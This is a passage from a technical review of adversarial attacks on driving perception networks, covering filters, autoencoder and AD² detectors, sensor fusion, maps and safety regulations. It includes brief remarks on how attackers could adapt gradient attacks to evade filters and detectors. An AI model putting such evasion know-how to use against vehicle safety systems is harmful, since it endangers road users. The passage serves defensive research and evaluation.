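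The table gives the average error in the estimated distance to the car ahead, in metres. A positive error means the network placed the car too far away.

| Filter | 0–20 m, random noise | 0–20 m, Auto-PGD | 60–80 m, random noise | 60–80 m, Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 34.45 | 0.14 | 8.49 |
| Median blurring | −0.02 | 25.57 | −1.89 | 2.20 |
| Fewer brightness levels | 1.66 | 28.87 | −2.57 | 0.94 |
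| Random changes | 4.51 | 5.04 | −24.18 | −21.25 |
| Diffusion model | −1.06 | 4.98 | −5.27 | −3.77 |

The random filter's errors are nearly the same whether the image contains harmless noise or a strong attack, so most of them must come from the filter itself, even though it appears to be one of the two best defences at short range. It makes near cars seem further away and distant cars seem nearer, as if the network could no longer estimate distance well and output a typical value instead. A car using this filter would brake for traffic that is still far ahead.

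The diffusion model did less damage of this kind, but it took one to two seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 to 28 metres. The simpler filters took about 20 milliseconds. Individual errors may also be larger than all these averages, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

Filters worked better for stop signs. Under attack by the fast gradient sign method, YOLOv8 found 61% of the signs without a filter, 75% after median blurring and 94% after the diffusion model had rebuilt the image. Contrastive learning, which trains a network to produce similar features for altered versions of the same picture, did not help against this attack, and detectors trained that way found 52% to 59% of the signs. Chen and colleagues do not describe an adaptive test of any of these defences.

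Martinović, Mateo Sanguino and colleagues (2025), in *One Possible Path Towards a More Robust Task of Traffic Sign Classification*, trained an autoencoder as a filter specifically for signs. An autoencoder is a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. They trained theirs to produce clean originals from attacked pictures of German signs. The sign classifier behind it was 98.8% accurate without an attack, but the strongest single-step attack reduced that to 25.5%.

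The autoencoder filter recovered at most about 10 percentage points of accuracy under the fast gradient sign method and about 30 under projected gradient descent. The researchers judge the 10-point gain inadequate for a car. They too describe no adaptive test, and an attacker who knew about the filter could compute gradients through it as easily as through the classifier.

### Detecting an attack

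A detector adds a second decision boundary, between images the car accepts and those it rejects. Martinović and colleagues built a detector from an autoencoder trained only on clean signs. The autoencoder had not learned to reconstruct attacked images, so a poor reconstruction suggested an attack. The detector caught 94% of attacked signs when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.1, but it did not work for much smaller changes.

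The researchers then trained an autoencoder on the classifier's internal features instead of on the images. It caught between 72% and 100% of attacks, depending on their strength, but also raised a false alarm on about 70% of clean signs. They consider that acceptable because a false alarm only makes the car act cautiously.

This seems too generous. A device that flagged 70% of all signs at random would also catch 70% of the attacks, so the detector was barely better than chance on the weakest ones. If one sign in 1,000 were altered, and the detector caught every altered sign at the same false-alarm rate, only about one alarm in 700 would be genuine. A car that handed control to the driver at every alarm would do so at most of the signs it passed.

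Sahu and colleagues tested their detector, AD², on attacks they had first shown to be harmful in simulated driving. They ran Transfuser and Interfuser on a busy 1.1-kilometre route and attacked only the cameras. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light.

| Attack on the cameras | Transfuser | Interfuser |
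|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur, every frame | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur, every 11th frame | 36 | 70 |
| Ghost objects, every frame | 5.4 | 50 |
| Severe coloured strips, every frame | 0.3 | 60 |
| Severe coloured strips, every 4th frame | 100 | 12.6 |

Continuous blur clearly stopped both systems from driving properly. The smaller differences in score mean little, because one collision with a vehicle on an otherwise perfect drive reduces the score to 60. Interfuser scored 74 without an attack because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time, and it scored higher under several of the attacks. A single short route is not enough to rank them.

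AD² compares images from three cameras at two moments a twentieth of a second apart. One part checks whether the overlapping views agree, and another checks whether the scene has changed more than it should have. The detector then labels each sample either "normal" or as one of the three attacks. It labelled all 4,450 test samples from a different route correctly, taking 0.16 milliseconds per sample.

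The researchers trained and tested the detector on the same three attacks, so its perfect score does not show whether it would detect others. They also tried methods that learn only what normal images look like. These easily detected the blur but could not distinguish images with ghost objects or coloured strips from normal ones. The detector raised no false alarms in 1,780 normal samples, but its true false-alarm rate could still be about 1 in 600. At 20 samples a second, that would mean a false alarm about every 30 seconds.

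Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that their attackers did not know about the detector. They argue that an attack adapted to evade it would need very precise sound waves or electromagnetic signals. This is a fair point for the blur and the strips, but not for the ghost objects, which are a digital attack computed with gradients. An attacker could add the detector's score to that calculation. The researchers suggest that after an alarm the car could switch to a backup controller that parks safely, but they have not yet tested one.

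### Second sensors, maps and tracking

Sahu and colleagues' driving tests also show that a spare sensor may help little. The lidar data stayed correct throughout, yet under continuous blur Transfuser covered only 65% of the route and committed so many offences that its score fell almost to zero. With severe coloured strips in every frame, it travelled only about three metres. A network that has learned to combine its sensors may never have driven with false data from one of them. The other sensor protects the car only if the software can identify which sensor is correct, or has a separate rule for acting on either one. The researchers attribute Interfuser's smaller losses to its safety controller, which limits the network's commands.

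Comparing cameras works best when an attack affects only one of them or affects them differently. A printed sticker on a sign looks the same from every camera and stays in place between frames, so a consistency check won't detect it. Lidar can't help either, because it can't detect the sign's printed markings.

A map can help where other sensors can't. Suppose a map marks a stop sign at a junction and is right 99% of the time, while the camera misses 2% of real signs and never detects one that isn't there. If the camera detects no sign, either it has missed a real one (0.99 × 0.02, or about 0.020) or the map is wrong (0.01). Even without an attacker, the sign is therefore real about two times in three, and the car should prepare to stop.

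Maps are a weaker defence against false signs, because real roadworks and new speed limits are often missing from the map. A car could obey the lower of the map's limit and the camera's, which would prevent an altered sign from making it speed, but an attacker could still make it brake hard on a motorway. The car also needs to know its position to use the map, so false satellite-positioning signals could make it look up the wrong junction. If the manufacturer builds the map from its cars' camera reports, an altered sign that fools many cars could be added to the map.

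Martinović and colleagues expect future signs to carry radio tags. The tags would give the car a second way to read a sign, but an attacker could copy or forge a tag unless it had a secure digital signature.

Tracking over time removes intermittent errors but not those that persist from frame to frame, and a sticker made to work at many distances is designed to cause persistent errors. As with the commercial cars that store detected signs, keeping detections for longer makes real objects harder to hide, but it also makes false ones harder to remove. Engineers therefore have to set the tracker according to which mistake would do more harm.

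### What safety rules ask for

None of the main rules sets a minimum robust accuracy. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is the international specification for the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It covers dangerous behaviour caused by errors or weaknesses in the AI systems of series-production vehicles other than mopeds. A manufacturer that follows it must argue, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable, including evidence of how it chose the training data and tested the system. The specification is voluntary unless a contract or regulation makes it binding.

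Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and mentions adversarial examples among the attacks that developers must address where appropriate. But in the text adopted in 2024, Article 2 exempts products covered by certain older laws, including the law on vehicle approval, from most of the Act. Article 15 therefore does not apply directly to a car's sign recogniser. Instead, the European Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new technical rules under the vehicle laws.

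UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, took effect in 2021, and the EU has required it for all new cars since July 2024. The United States does not use the UN system of vehicle approval. Under the regulation, a manufacturer must have a certified system for managing cyber risks, assess the risks to each type of vehicle, and test whether its protective measures work. The manufacturer and the approval authority largely decide which tests to run, so testing with altered signs depends on whether the risk assessment identifies them as a threat.

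To be useful to an approval authority, a report of a test of this threat would have to state what the attacker knew and what changes they could make, and describe how the whole car behaved with and without the attack. The US standards institute NIST has a classification of attacks and countermeasures, which *Auto-ART* calls authoritative, that already provides terms for describing the attacker's knowledge and the allowed changes.

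Regulation 155 also requires manufacturers to keep watching for new attacks after the car is on sale, respond to them, and report to the authority at least once a year. This matters especially for defences without a proof, because a new attack can lower a car's robust accuracy even if the car has not changed.
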